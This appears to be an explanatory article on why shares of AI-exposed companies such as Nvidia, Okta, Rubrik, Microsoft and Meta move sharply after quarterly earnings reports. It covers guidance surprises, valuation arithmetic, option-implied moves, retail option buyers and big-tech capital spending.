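# Why large AI-exposed shares move several percent on one earnings report, and how this compares with the dot-com era

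## What a quarterly report tells investors and how a share price responds

Companies listed on American stock exchanges publish their results every three months, and investors reassess each company's value within hours. For an AI-exposed company, meaning one whose expected profits depend heavily on spending on artificial intelligence or on sales of it, this often moves the share price by 5 to 15 percent in a day. Sometimes the price falls even though the company earned more than anyone had forecast. Internet and technology shares moved in similar ways during the dot-com era, their boom and collapse from about 1998 to 2002. Much of the movement in both periods depends on what investors learn from a report, what they had expected beforehand, and how a modest change in the outlook can cut a share price by a tenth.

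### What comes out, and when

A company reports its quarterly results in a press release some weeks after the quarter ends. Apple's 2025 financial year ended on 27 September and it released its results on 30 October, according to a textbook chapter, *Post-earnings announcement drift*. Most companies publish when the exchange is closed, before 9:30 a.m. or after 4 p.m. in New York, and then take questions from analysts on a conference call. Some trading continues while the exchange is closed, so the first price after a report often comes from a market with far fewer buyers and sellers than during the day.

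An earnings release usually gives past results first and then the company's forecast. Okta (2026), whose software checks the identity of people logging in to company systems, followed this order in its August release. It reported revenue and profit, along with the cash the business had generated ($227 million, or 28 percent of revenue) and the cash it held at the end of July ($2.299 billion). It then gave a "financial outlook", which forecast revenue of $813 million to $817 million for the following quarter. A company's own forecast for the coming quarter or year is called guidance, and companies give it voluntarily.

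Companies usually report profit in two versions. One follows the standard American accounting rules. The other, called "adjusted" or "non-GAAP" profit, leaves out costs that the company regards as unrepresentative, typically including pay in shares. The difference can be large. Okta's profit for the quarter to the end of October 2026 was $0.67 a share under the accounting rules and $1.04 adjusted, according to *Okta Stock Beat, Topped $5 Billion in Backlog, and Still Dropped 8%* (Ehsan, 2026). Analysts mostly forecast the adjusted figure, so headlines about "beating" or "missing" nearly always refer to that one.

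### The expectation already in the price

Investors respond to the gap between a company's results and what they had expected. Suppose they all expect profit to rise 40 percent and the share price already reflects that. A reported rise of 40 percent gives them no reason to pay more, and a rise of 35 percent gives them a reason to pay less, even though it would be an excellent result for most companies. Much of the news has usually reached investors by other routes before the report. EventStudyTools' *Earnings Announcements* summarises a 1968 study of 261 companies by Ray Ball and Philip Brown, who found that the market had anticipated roughly 85 to 90 percent of the information in annual earnings before the release.

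The usual measure of expectations is the consensus estimate, the average of analysts' published forecasts for revenue or profit. The earnings surprise is the gap between the reported figure and that average. This measure is convenient but rough, because analysts update at different times and many companies guide low so that they can beat their own guidance. Okta called its August guidance "prudent". The consensus was $816 million, within the company's guidance range, and Okta then reported $834 million. An investor who knew the company's habits would have expected more than $816 million. Traders call such an unofficial expectation the whisper number. Nobody publishes it reliably, so outsiders can be puzzled when a company beats the consensus but misses the whisper number and its share price falls.

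Two more terms help describe how much investors expect from a company. Market value is the share price times the number of shares; Okta's was about $34.5 billion on the evening of its December report. The multiple, or price-earnings ratio, is the share price divided by yearly profit per share. Okta closed at $206.28 that day, and four quarters of profit at $1.04 a share would total $4.16, for a multiple of about 50. At that multiple, one quarter's profit equals about half a percent of the share price, so buyers are paying mainly for profits in later years.

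The price response also depends on positioning, which is how much of a company's stock investors already hold, have borrowed against, or have bet on through options. If most of the funds that want the stock already own it, there are few new buyers after good news but many sellers after bad news, some of whom have loans to repay. The DeepSeek sell-off of January 2025 provides evidence that positioning moves prices.

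### A price as a claim on future profits

In the textbook account, a share is worth the sum of the profits it will bring its owner, with each year's profit marked down for the wait and the risk. The rate of the markdown is the discount rate: at 10 percent, a dollar due in a year is worth about 91 cents now. Forecasting every year separately is impractical, so analysts often forecast for a few years and then assume that the share will sell at some multiple of profit at the end. For a company that reinvests everything in the meantime, this gives

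price today = *M* × *E* × (1 + *g*)⁵ ÷ (1 + *r*)⁵

where *E* is this year's profit per share, *g* the expected yearly growth, *r* the discount rate and *M* the multiple five years from now.

Suppose a company earns $1 a share, and investors expect its profit to grow 30 percent a year for five years and its shares to then sell for 25 times profit. Profit in year five would be $3.71 a share and the share price about $93, which is worth $57.60 today at a discount rate of 10 percent. If a quarterly report leads investors to lower their growth forecast to 27 percent, profit in year five falls to $3.30 and today's price to $51.30, a loss of 11 percent, even though the company would still be growing faster than almost any other. The percentage loss would be the same with a different multiple or discount rate, as long as both stayed the same before and after the report.

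The same proportional cut does much less to a slow-growing company:

| Expected yearly growth | Year-five profit, from $1 today | Change in price |
|---|---|---|
| 30% cut to 27% | $3.71 to $3.30 | −11.0% |
| 5% cut to 4.5% | $1.28 to $1.25 | −2.4% |
| 30% cut to 29% | $3.71 to $3.57 | −3.8% |
| 5% cut to 4% | $1.28 to $1.22 | −4.7% |

Fast growth doesn't by itself make a share price fragile. If expected growth falls by one full point at both companies, the slow-growing one actually loses slightly more of its value. The losses of 11 percent and 2.4 percent differ so much because the example assumes that investors revise growth forecasts roughly in proportion to their size, from 30 percent to 27 for the fast-growing company and from 5 percent to 4.5 for the slow one. That assumption seems fair, because nobody knows within a few points how fast the market for AI chips will grow, whereas investors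 can judge a soap maker by decades of steady sales. The loss is also larger when investors expect fast growth to last longer. If they had counted on ten years at 30 percent and now expect ten at 27, the loss is 21 percent.

The example also holds the later multiple and the discount rate constant, though both change in practice. When growth disappoints, investors often conclude that the share will deserve a lower multiple too, which compounds the loss. Cutting growth from 30 to 27 percent and the later multiple from 25 to 22 lowers the price by 22 percent. The discount rate rises and falls with interest rates and investors' appetite for risk. Raising it from 10 to 10.5 percent lowers the price by a little over 2 percent in this example, and by more if the later multiple also falls, as it probably would. Economists have long disagreed about how much of real price movement comes from changes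 in expected cash flow and how much from changes in discount rates. Using analysts' forecasts, Chen and Zhao (2007), in *What Drives Stock Price Movement?*, found that changes in expected cash flow matter more the longer the horizon, and far outweigh changes in discount rates over periods longer than three years. Interest rates and mood could still account for much of the movement over a single day.

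### Guidance against results: Rubrik and Okta

Two software companies reported within a day of each other around the start of December 2026, and both beat the consensus. Their reports separate past results from outlook unusually clearly, though neither is a pure example of an AI-exposed company (Ehsan describes the AI part of Okta's business as still small).

Rubrik, a cybersecurity company, reported earnings after the market closed on 30 November. Its revenue of $461.5 million beat estimates by $31.03 million, or about 7 percent, and its adjusted profit of $0.27 a share beat them by $0.19, according to EconoTimes' *Rubrik Reports Fiscal Third-Quarter Revenue of $461.5 Million* (2026). Rubrik also raised its full-year forecast. The next day its shares fell more than 13 percent, while the S&P 500 index of large American companies rose 0.8 percent. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally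 extends into December* (2026) and Mauck's *Rubrik Beat Earnings Estimates and Still Plunged* (2026) both attributed the fall to disappointment with guidance.

The disappointing part was the forecast. Rubrik, which had just grown 32 percent in a year, expected revenue of $456 million to $458 million for the next quarter, slightly less than in the quarter it had finished, according to EconoTimes' *Rubrik Guides Fiscal Fourth-Quarter Revenue Below Third-Quarter Sales* (2026). The results also showed a sign of slowing. Investors in subscription businesses watch the yearly value of the contracts a company adds each quarter, and growth in that figure had dropped from 35 to 25 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Rubrik Raises Fiscal 2027 Outlook as Subscription Growth Slows* (2026). Investors who had counted on years of growth at the old pace had reason to recalculate what the shares were worth.

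Okta published its report after trading closed on 1 December, so the report cannot have caused the 4.59 percent fall in its share price that day, although Xinhua listed that fall next to Rubrik's as a response to guidance. After the report, the price dropped about 8 percent in evening trading, to roughly $189. Revenue, profit and the backlog of signed contracts had all beaten the consensus, but the company forecast adjusted profit of $0.97 to $0.99 a share for the next quarter, below the $1.03 analysts had expected.

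Okta earned 11 cents a share more than analysts had forecast for the quarter just ended, but the midpoint of its guidance for the next quarter was 5 cents below their forecast. The share price fell $17 that evening. Both differences in earnings are far smaller than that fall, so sellers must have taken the 5 cents as a sign of lower profits for years to come, or decided that they had overpaid. They had some reason to think they had overpaid, because the share price had risen 139 percent since the start of the year.

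On 2 December, the first full session after its report, Okta fell nearly 8 percent in early trading but by midday was 3.7 percent above the previous close, according to *옥타, 4Q 가이던스 실망감 딛고 상승 전환…주가 4%↑* (2026) in the South Korean financial daily 이데일리. It closed up about 2 percent, according to *美股异动丨Okta盘前涨5%，昨日探底回升，瑞银维持看多* (2026), a Chinese market report from 中金在线, which adds that analysts at the bank UBS considered the quarter healthy but not exceptional. Rubrik also rebounded, and on the afternoon of 3 December it was up 12.6 percent from its opening price, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Rubrik (RBRK) Stock Jumps 12.6% Today* (2026). Other security shares were also rising that day.

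Rubrik is a fair example of guidance outweighing results over a full day, but at Okta it did so only for one evening and part of a morning. Ehsan offers a reason buyers may have returned to Okta. Its finance chief said the company was coming off "two extraordinary quarters" and had kept its usual approach to guidance, which suggests some of the apparent slowdown reflected caution.

Broader evidence does favour guidance. *Explaining firms' earnings announcement stock returns* (Hand, Laurion and colleagues, 2021) used forecasts of 34 items in American companies' reports, some from analysts and some from management, to test which surprises were associated with the share's move around the announcement. From 2008 to 2016, the surprise in sales guidance for the next quarter mattered most, followed by surprises in sales for the quarter just finished, in guidance on yearly profit, and then in the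 profit figure that usually makes the headline. Surprises in expenses or the balance sheet had no reliable effect.

### How much a normal report moves a share

Reporting days don't determine how the average company's shares perform, though cases like these can make it seem that they do. Researchers have measured the effect of earnings reports on share prices in several ways since the 1960s.

Beaver (1968), in *Information Content of Annual Earnings Announcements*, asked whether investors responded to company accounts. He took 506 annual announcements by 143 companies between 1961 and 1965 and compared price changes and trading volume in the week of each announcement with those in ordinary weeks. He measured price changes by removing the part of each share's movement that followed the general market and squaring the remainder, so that rises and falls counted alike. Price changes in the announcement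 week were unusually large, and trading volume was about 1.5 times its normal level, according to the reading of Beaver's chart in Gow (2026), *Solutions for 'Beaver (1968)'*. Studying both measures was useful because if all investors agree on what a report means, the price can jump with hardly any trading, while heavy trading at a steady price suggests that they disagree.

Beaver's companies were not typical, though. He chose ones that seldom appeared in the news and whose financial year did not end in December, so that their accounts stood out. In 2000 Linda Bamber, Theodore Christensen and Kenneth Gaver reran his test on the same years and found that most individual announcements brought no unusual price change, which the average had hidden. A textbook chapter titled *Beaver (1968)* goes through their criticism and then repeats the test on New York Stock Exchange companies in the 2010s.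 It still finds a spike in price movement and volume, which in daily data falls almost entirely on the day of the announcement and the day after. The average can spike even when most announcements are quiet, if a minority of reports cause very large moves.

*How much new information is there in earnings?* (Ball and Shivakumar, 2008) measures how much of the movement in share prices over a year comes in the short windows around the four quarterly reports. It regresses each share's return for the year on its returns in those windows. The R², the proportion of variation that the windows account for, averaged about 5 to 9 percent, so one report brings about 1 to 2 percent of the year's information.

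If each window lasts three trading days, the four together cover 12 of the year's roughly 252 trading days, or 4.8 percent. The low end of the range is therefore about what we would expect if reporting days were no different from any others. Much of the remaining information arrives before the report, in management forecasts and analysts' revisions.

Ball and Shivakumar's average is compatible with a 10 percent jump after a report. If a volatile share typically moves 3 percent a day, a single 10 percent day makes up only about 4 percent of the sum of its squared daily moves over a year, and four such days make up about 15 percent. A share can therefore jump after every report and still do most of its moving on other days. The average also covers many companies of different sizes in the years before 2008, and reactions to reports have grown since the start of the century.

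Even on the day of the report, the published numbers explain little of the price move. Hand and colleagues found that the headline profit surprise alone accounted for 2.8 percent of the differences between companies' price moves around their reports. Using all 34 surprises raised this to 7.7 percent, and ranking them by size, which drops the assumption that a surprise twice as big moves the price twice as far, raised it to 13.4 percent. Some of the remaining 85-plus percent must reflect things the published consensus doesn't capture, such as whisper numbers, answers on the conference call and how investors were positioned. Some is probably noise. Confident accounts of why a particular share fell therefore deserve some suspicion. Xinhua, for example, attributed one fall to something that happened after it.

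The rates above come from whole populations of companies, but the cases that follow are well known because the share moved sharply and journalists wrote about it. They can illustrate how a large move happens, but can't be used to estimate how often one does. A headline may also capture only the first reaction to a report. "Dropped 8%" was accurate about Okta on the evening of 1 December, but by the next close the share was up. A 10 percent move is also more unusual for some companies than for others. Option prices show how large a move traders expect in either direction, called the implied move, which the section on Nvidia's reports calculates. Estimating how often AI-exposed shares move by 5 to 15 percent would require counting every report by every such company over the same years, including those after which the share moved 1 percent and nobody wrote about it.

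## Nvidia's reports from May 2023 to August 2026

Nvidia designs the processors that train and run most AI models, and investors treat its reports as news about the whole AI boom. Its market value was about $1.15 trillion in late August 2023, according to WTOP's *A look at Nvidia's latest results* (2025), and more than $5 trillion three years later. Its revenue kept beating the consensus forecast throughout this period, but its share price, which had jumped after the early reports, fell after most of those in 2025 and 2026.

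### Nine reports

The table covers nine of Nvidia's reports. Nvidia's financial year ends in late January, so the quarter it reported in August 2026 was the second of fiscal 2027. Consensus figures differ a little between data providers, changes in market value are approximate, and dashes mark missing figures.

| Report | Revenue vs consensus, $bn | Next-quarter guidance vs consensus, $bn | Implied move | Next-day move | Change in market value |
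|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 7.2 vs 6.5 (+10%) | 11.0 vs 7.2 (+54%) | — | +24% | +$184bn |
| Feb 2024 | 22.1 vs 20.6 (+7%) | 24.0 vs 22.2 (+8%) | 11% | +16% | +$277bn |
| Aug 2024 | 30.0 vs 28.7 (+5%) | 32.5 vs 31.8 (+2%) | 9.8% | −6.4% | −$197bn |
| Feb 2025 | 39.3 vs 38.1 (+3%) | 43.0 vs 41.8 (+3%) | — | −8.5% | −$274bn |
| Aug 2025 | 46.7 vs 46.3 (+1%) | 54.0 vs 53.1 (+2%) | 6% | −0.8% | −$35bn |
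| Nov 2025 | 57.0 vs 54.9 (+4%) | 65.0 vs 61.7 (+5%) | 7% | −3.2% | −$143bn |
| Feb 2026 | 68.1 vs 66.2 (+3%) | 78.0 vs 72.6 (+7%) | — | −5.5% | −$260bn |
| May 2026 | 81.6 | — | 6.5% | about −1.6% | — |
| Aug 2026 | 96.2 vs 92.2 (+4%) | 108.0 vs 105.2 (+3%) | 5.4% | +8.7% | +$442bn |

Revenue is a more reliable measure than profit here because in 2026 Nvidia began counting stock-based pay as a cost in its adjusted profit. In its August 2026 release, Nvidia restated adjusted profit for the quarter to July 2025 as $1.01 a share, down from the $1.05 it first reported (Nvidia, 2026).

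The May 2026 move is inferred from an average. Phillips (2026), in *Nvidia Reports in About an Hour*, calculated that the share moved 4.0 percent on average, up or down, on the day after the eight reports from November 2024 to August 2026, and that it fell after five of them. The eight moves therefore add up to 32 points. The seven moves other than May 2026, which include small rises in November 2024 and May 2025, add up to a little over 30, and only four of them were falls, so the share should have fallen between 1 and 2 percent in May 2026.

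In May 2023 Nvidia forecast revenue of $11.0 billion for the next quarter, when analysts expected $7.2 billion. The gap was so wide that investors also had to revise their forecasts for every later year, and the share price rose 24 percent even though it had already roughly doubled since January. Nine months later Nvidia's forecast was only 8 percent above analysts' expectations, and the price rose 16 percent. The price change is therefore not proportional to the surprise about the next quarter.

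The later moves in the table are smaller and harder to explain. In August 2025 total revenue beat forecasts, but data centre sales were $41.1 billion against an expected $41.29 billion, according to XTB's *Nvidia shares slide 2% after earnings report* (2025). The share fell about 2.4 percent that evening over this half-percent shortfall in one division, then recovered most of the loss by the next close. In November 2025 it rose about 5 percent the morning after the report but closed 3.2 percent down, on a day when the S&P 500 lost about 1.6 percent. Nvidia's results had not changed during the day, and part of the fall reflected the wider market. The same must be true of some other moves in the table.

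### Why the same beat earned less

Nvidia's share has moved in opposite directions after reports that beat the consensus by similar margins. Guidance was 8 percent above the consensus in February 2024 and 7 percent above it in February 2026, but the share rose 16 percent after the first report and fell 5.5 percent after the second. In both August 2024 and August 2026, revenue was 4 to 5 percent above the consensus and guidance 2 to 3 percent above it, but the share fell 6.4 percent in 2024 and rose 8.7 percent in 2026.

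Part of the explanation is that Nvidia's beats became predictable. In three successive reports from August 2025, it forecast revenue of $54.0 billion, $65.0 billion and $78.0 billion, and then reported $57.0 billion, $68.1 billion and $81.6 billion, beating its forecasts by 5.6, 4.8 and 4.6 percent. An investor who added 5 percent to each forecast would have been within about half a percent of the result each time. The $68.1 billion reported in February 2026 would not have surprised that investor, although it was 3 percent above the analyst consensus of $66.2 billion. That consensus was higher than Nvidia's forecast, so analysts had expected part of the beat but not all of it.

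Guidance also has a whisper number, which was a range of $105 billion to $108 billion before the August 2026 report (Gerut, 2026, *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*). Nvidia guided to $108 billion, which beat the published consensus by nearly $3 billion but only matched the top of the whisper range.

Habit is a weaker explanation for the share's fall in February 2026, when guidance beat the consensus by more than at any other report in the table since February 2024. More likely, a strong quarter no longer changed investors' view of later years.

 

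Like Okta, Nvidia beat profit forecasts by amounts that were tiny next to its share price. In August 2026 its adjusted profit was $2.22 a share, while analysts had expected $2.06 to $2.09. The extra 13 to 16 cents was less than a tenth of a percent of the share price, which was about $209.66. In 2023 beating forecasts still changed the long-term outlook, because hardly anyone knew how large the market for AI chips would be. By 2026 investors had seen Nvidia beat forecasts for three years, and another good quarter did little to settle their doubts about how long customers would keep spending at this rate.

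### What was different in August 2026

Nvidia's release on 26 August gave the usual outlook for one quarter ahead. The shares slipped by almost 2 percent, according to XTB's *Nvidia shares react to solid earnings report and stonger guidance* (2026), in line with the pattern of the previous two years. Then Colette Kress, the finance chief, told investors that revenue would grow by about 70 percent in fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028, compared with the 44 percent analysts had expected. The shares were up almost 4 percent about 70 minutes after the release, and the gain passed 5 percent during the conference call, according to Fortune (2026). They closed the next day at $227.98, up 8.74 percent, on about twice the usual trading volume, according to The Motley Fool's *Stock Market Today, Aug. 27* (2026).

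The order of events makes the cause of the price move easier to identify here than in most cases. For a short time, investors knew that results had beaten expectations and had the quarterly guidance, but not the year-ahead forecast, and the share price fell. Evening trading is thin, so this first dip could have been noise, but the rise that followed was too large and lasted too long to be noise.

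Nvidia had never before given a forecast a year ahead, so investors had no past pattern to allow for when judging it. The forecast also covered the period they were worried about. Jensen Huang, then the chief executive, said that demand was growing faster than 70 percent and that supply was the limit, which made the forecast look more like a production plan than a sales target.

Gerut calculates that 70 percent growth implied revenue of $690 billion to $700 billion, 21 to 23 percent more than the roughly $570 billion in analysts' models. If investors had raised their profit forecasts for every later year by the same percentage and kept the same multiple, the share price would have risen by that percentage too, but it rose by less than half as much. Lower profit margins account for some of the difference. *Nvidia Shares Surge 9% After Forecasting 70% Sales Growth* (Kumar, 2026) reports that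 Nvidia expected its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the product, to fall from 75 percent to 72 or 73 percent in fiscal 2028. That would reduce the increase in gross profit to between 16 and 20 percent. Some investors had probably already expected more than the consensus. Others distrusted the quality of the demand because Nvidia invests in some of its customers and guarantees up to $108.5 billion of obligations connected with others, which critics call circular financing.

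By the Monday before the report, Nvidia's shares had also fallen for seven sessions in a row and were up 11.7 percent for the year, compared with 61 percent for an index of semiconductor companies, according to The News International's *Nvidia shares face $280B swing after earnings, Options show* (2026). Investors who had bought other chip companies instead had room to buy Nvidia on good news. The shares had lost their August gain by mid-November, after Huang's resignation (covered in a later section).

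### How option prices give an implied move

An option gives its buyer the right to trade a share at a fixed price until a set date. A call is a right to buy, and a put is a right to sell. Someone who buys one of each, with the fixed price equal to the current share price, holds a straddle, which pays off if the share moves far enough in either direction to cover the cost of the two options. The more traders expect the share to move, the more a straddle costs.

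Traders usually quote that expectation as a volatility, the standard deviation of a share's returns scaled to one year. The implied volatility is the volatility at which the Black–Scholes formula, the standard way to price an option, gives the option's market price. If daily moves are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up, so a share whose daily returns have a standard deviation of 2.5 percent has a yearly volatility of 2.5 × √252, or about 40 percent, because a year has about 252 trading days.

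A scheduled report upsets this, because one day carries far more variance than the others. Dubinsky and Johannes (2006), in *Anticipated uncertainty, earning announcements and equity options*, treated the report as a single jump on a known date and added its variance to that of ordinary trading. A fuller version, written with Andreas Kaeck and Norman Seeger, appeared in the *Review of Financial Studies* in 2019. For an option with one report before it expires,

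*IV*² × *T* = *σ*² × *T* + *J*²

where *IV* is the implied volatility, *T* the time to expiry in years, *σ* the ordinary volatility and *J* the standard deviation of the jump. Solving for *J* gives the size of move that option prices attach to the report.

Take an option with five trading days left, an implied volatility of 80 percent, and a share whose ordinary daily moves have a standard deviation of 2.5 percent:

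- The variance over all five days is 0.80² × 5/252 = 0.0127.
- Four ordinary days use up 4 × 0.025² = 0.0025 of it.
- The report day is left with 0.0102, whose square root is 10.1 percent.

For a normal distribution, the average absolute move is about 0.8 times the standard deviation, so here it is about 8 percent. Many traders take a shortcut and divide the price of the straddle by the share price. In this example that gives about 9 percent, which is slightly too high because the straddle also covers the four ordinary days.

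The example assumes that we know the ordinary volatility. Dubinsky and Johannes avoided that assumption by using two options that expire on different dates. The report has the same variance in both, but it is spread over less time in the shorter one, which therefore has the higher implied volatility:

*J*² = (*IV*₁² − *IV*₂²) ÷ (1/*T*₁ − 1/*T*₂)

They worked this through for Intel, which reported after the close on 18 April 2000. Implied volatility was 95.8 percent for options with about four days left and 65.9 percent for those with about 24 days left. The formula gives a jump of 9.6 percent. Using that in the first equation gives an ordinary volatility of about 58 percent, and the next day the implied volatility of the shorter option did fall, to 55.3 percent. Traders call this drop the volatility crush. Because of it, an option can lose value after a report even when the share moves the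 way its buyer hoped.

The method assumes that prices respond with a jump, which seems safe. *Warp Speed Price Moves* (Christensen, Timmermann and Veliyev, 2024) tested this with after-hours trading data and found that earnings announcements almost always make the announcing company's share price jump.

An implied move can include a charge for risk as well as a forecast, though. Dealers who sell options normally limit their risk by trading the share as its price changes, but they can't do that when the price jumps overnight, so they may charge extra. Dubinsky and Johannes found mixed evidence of such a premium among 20 companies from 1996 to 2004. *Option Pricing of Earnings Announcement Risks* (Dubinsky, Johannes and colleagues, 2017) found it consistently among the 50 most actively traded companies of each year since 2000, and buyers of straddles lost about 8 percent per report.

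### Implied and actual moves at Nvidia

Before the August 2026 report, option prices implied a move of 5.4 percent in either direction, down from 6.5 percent before the May report. A 5.4 percent move was worth about $280 billion, more than the market value of roughly nine in ten S&P 500 companies. If 5.4 percent was the average move traders expected, the standard deviation was about 6.8 percent, and the actual rise of 8.74 percent was 1.3 standard deviations. A normal distribution produces a move at least that large, in either direction, about one time in five.

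The News International also compares the 5.4 percent with a "12-quarter historical average of 7.4%" from the options analytics firm ORATS, but does not specify what was averaged. 金融界's *英伟达(NVDA.US)财报考验AI信仰* (2026) takes it to be the average of the share's past moves. However, Nvidia's actual moves after the twelve reports from August 2023 to May 2026 averaged about 5 percent, even including the 16 percent jump of February 2024, so 7.4 percent fits an average of implied moves better.

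Matt Amberson, the founder of ORATS, saw the low implied move as a sign of "some complacency" and of Nvidia becoming more predictable. Chris Murphy of the trading firm Susquehanna said that Nvidia had often moved less than options implied over the previous two years. He said the era of 10, 15 and 20 percent moves was "kind of over".

The table mostly supports Murphy. It gives both implied and actual moves for four reports between August 2024 and May 2026, and the actual move was smaller each time, averaging 3.0 percent against an implied 7.3 percent. The count alone is weak evidence. If options are priced correctly and the implied move is an average, the actual move should fall short of it about 58 percent of the time, and four in a row would happen by luck about one time in nine. The table has no implied move for February 2025, when the shares fell 8.5 percent, and that fall may well have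 exceeded it.

Phillips's average is better evidence because it includes every report. Without August 2026, the other seven of his eight moves average 3.3 percent, about half of what options implied before May 2026. Two days after Reuters reported Murphy's remark, the share moved 8.7 percent, much more than the 5.4 percent that options had implied. One report doesn't refute the tendency, and the move was still smaller than the double-digit ones Murphy was talking about. In dollars, however, the gain was $442 billion, more than twice that of May 2023.

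### Small investors who buy options before reports

If options bought before earnings reports tend to cost more than they pay back, their buyers tend to lose money. *Losing is Optional* (de Silva, So and Smith, 2023) examines who those buyers are. It combines 32,758 quarterly announcements by American companies from January 2010 to February 2021 with trading records from two Nasdaq exchanges, which handled about a quarter of all option volume. The records separate professional traders from ordinary customers, who place fewer than about 390 orders a day. The paper uses ordinary customers as its measure of small investors, though this group may include a few small professional firms.

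To measure how large a move the market expected, they compared the implied volatility of 30-day and 60-day options, much as in the Intel example. They took the measurement five days before each report, before most of the small investors started buying, so that this buying would not inflate it.

Small investors bought options, mainly calls, most heavily before the reports with the largest expected moves, especially when newspapers had covered the company beforehand. Dealers sold them the options and raised their prices. Just before a report, its implied variance was about 40 percent higher where small investors bought most than where they bought nothing.

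The buyers then lost money in three ways. They overpaid, since straddles on the reports with the largest expected moves returned 11 percentage points less on the day than straddles on those with the smallest. Wide gaps between buying and selling prices cost them about 9 percent of their investment before the reports with the largest expected moves. They also held the options after the reports, while the options kept losing value for two more weeks. De Silva and colleagues estimate total losses of 5 to 9 percent on the average report and 10 to 14 percent on those with the largest expected moves, or about $3 billion over the whole period.

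Nvidia is the kind of heavily covered company that attracts these buyers, but its options are among the most traded in the world, so the gap between buying and selling prices is probably much narrower than in the study. Results also vary widely from one report to the next. Ignoring trading costs and any value left in the options, someone who paid 6.5 percent of the share price for a straddle before the May 2026 report would have lost about three-quarters of the money by the next close. A straddle bought for 5.4 percent before the August report would have made a profit of about 60 percent.

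## Reports by Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon, 2025 to 2026

By 2026 the main doubt about Nvidia was how long its customers would keep buying. Four of the largest are Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet, the parent company of Google. They pay for chips and data centres out of capital spending, which is money spent on long-lived assets, so a bigger budget at any of them is good news for Nvidia. The effect on the company's own shareholders depends on what the equipment will earn. These companies' shares have moved in opposite directions after similar spending announcements, sometimes on the same day.

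Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon rent out computing power over the internet through their cloud businesses, Azure, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services (AWS), and investors can see how fast those businesses grow. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses most of its equipment to improve its own products. Advertising brought in $63.06 billion of Meta's $64.60 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026).

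The table shows, in billions of dollars, how the companies' capital spending plans for 2026 changed during the year. The figures are from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), and EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same figures for October.

| Company | Plan in January | Plan in July | Plan in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
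| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 630–660 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

The total rose by roughly $90 billion between January and July and then hardly changed. The shares nevertheless moved sharply in October.

### Same evening, opposite moves

Companies that report on the same evening face the same interest rates and market mood the next day, so these factors cannot explain why one share rises and the other falls. Comparing such companies is a natural experiment, though a rough one, because they still differ in their businesses, valuation multiples and shareholders.

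| Report | Company | Revenue vs consensus, $bn | Growth from a year earlier | Capital spending, $bn | Next-day move | Change in market value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 Oct 2025 | Meta | 51.2 vs 49.4 (+4%) | Advertising 26% | 70–72 planned for 2025, up from 66–72 | −11.3% | about −$210bn |
| 29 Oct 2025 | Alphabet | 102.3 vs 99.9 (+2%) | Cloud 34% | 91–93 planned for 2025, up from 85 | +2.5% | about +$85bn |
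| 28 Jan 2026 | Microsoft | 81.3 vs 80.3 (+1%) | Azure 39% | 37.5 in the quarter, up by about two-thirds | −10.0% | about −$357bn |
| 28 Jan 2026 | Meta | 59.9 vs 58.6 (+2%) | Advertising 24% | 115–135 planned for 2026, after 72 in 2025 | +10.4% | about +$176bn |

In October 2025 Meta reported a better quarter than Alphabet by most measures. Its revenue grew faster (26 percent against 16) and beat the consensus by more. A one-off tax charge of almost $16 billion cut Meta's profit to $1.05 a share. Without the charge it would have earned $7.25 a share, above the roughly $6.70 that analysts had expected. Meta also raised the midpoint of its spending plan for the year by about $2 billion, compared with $7 billion at Alphabet. Both companies warned that spending would rise considerably further in 2026.

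Growth in Alphabet's cloud business had picked up from 32 to 34 percent, so investors could see outside customers paying for the new equipment. Meta's revenue forecast for the next quarter only matched the consensus of about $57 billion and implied that growth would slow to 19 percent.

Three months later Meta announced a far larger spending increase. The midpoint of its 2026 plan was 73 percent above its 2025 spending and well above what analysts had expected. Its shares rose 10.4 percent. This time its revenue forecast for the next quarter, $53.5 billion to $56.5 billion, was 7 percent above the consensus at the midpoint and implied that growth would speed up to 30 percent. Shares of Microsoft, which unlike Meta has a cloud business, fell 10 percent. Azure's growth had slipped from 40 to 39 percent while spending jumped. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said Azure would have grown by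 more than 40 percent if it had received all the newly installed AI chips, some of which went to Microsoft's own products and research. Investors also worried about whether OpenAI, which accounted for about 45 percent of Microsoft's backlog of signed contracts, could pay.

Microsoft and Meta reported together again on 29 July 2026, and this time Microsoft's shares rose and Meta's fell. Microsoft's revenue was $90.0 billion against a forecast of $87.7 billion, and its shares rose almost 9 percent that evening while Meta's fell more than 6 percent, according to *盘后公布财报，微软涨近9%，Meta跌超6%* (2026) in the Chinese business newspaper 21世纪经济报道. Euronews' *Microsoft posts record profit on AI growth but Meta disappoints* (2026) put Microsoft's gain at 10 percent. In the first half hour of regular trading, Microsoft was up more than 15 percent and Meta down more than 9 percent, according to *Meta faller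 9 prosent, Microsoft stiger nesten 15 prosent* (2026) from the Norwegian news agency NTB. Venema's *Nasdaq Soars 679 Points as Microsoft Pops* (2026) described the day as a record surge for Microsoft.

Microsoft's spending plan was by then about a quarter higher than Fitzgerald's January estimate, while the midpoint of Meta's had risen by 10 percent. Microsoft's shares still rose in July, so high spending alone does not explain their fall in January. NTB quoted Chris Low of the brokerage FHN Financial, who called the split healthy because investors were still telling companies apart rather than buying whatever was already going up.

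### When spending reaches profit

Investors argue about these reports partly because capital spending lowers free cash flow and profit at different times. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus what it pays for property and equipment, so a $100 billion purchase lowers it by $100 billion as soon as the company pays. Profit falls much more slowly, because the company spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the equipment, recording a portion each year as depreciation.

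A company that spends $100 billion on servers and expects them to last five years records depreciation of $20 billion a year. If it expects them to last six years, it records $16.7 billion a year. The longer life raises profit before tax by $3.3 billion in each of the first five years and lowers it by $16.7 billion in the sixth, so total profit and the cash paid are the same either way. But at a tax rate of 20 percent and a price-to-earnings ratio of 25, the extra $3.3 billion of yearly profit would add about $67 billion to the company's market value if investors took it at face value.

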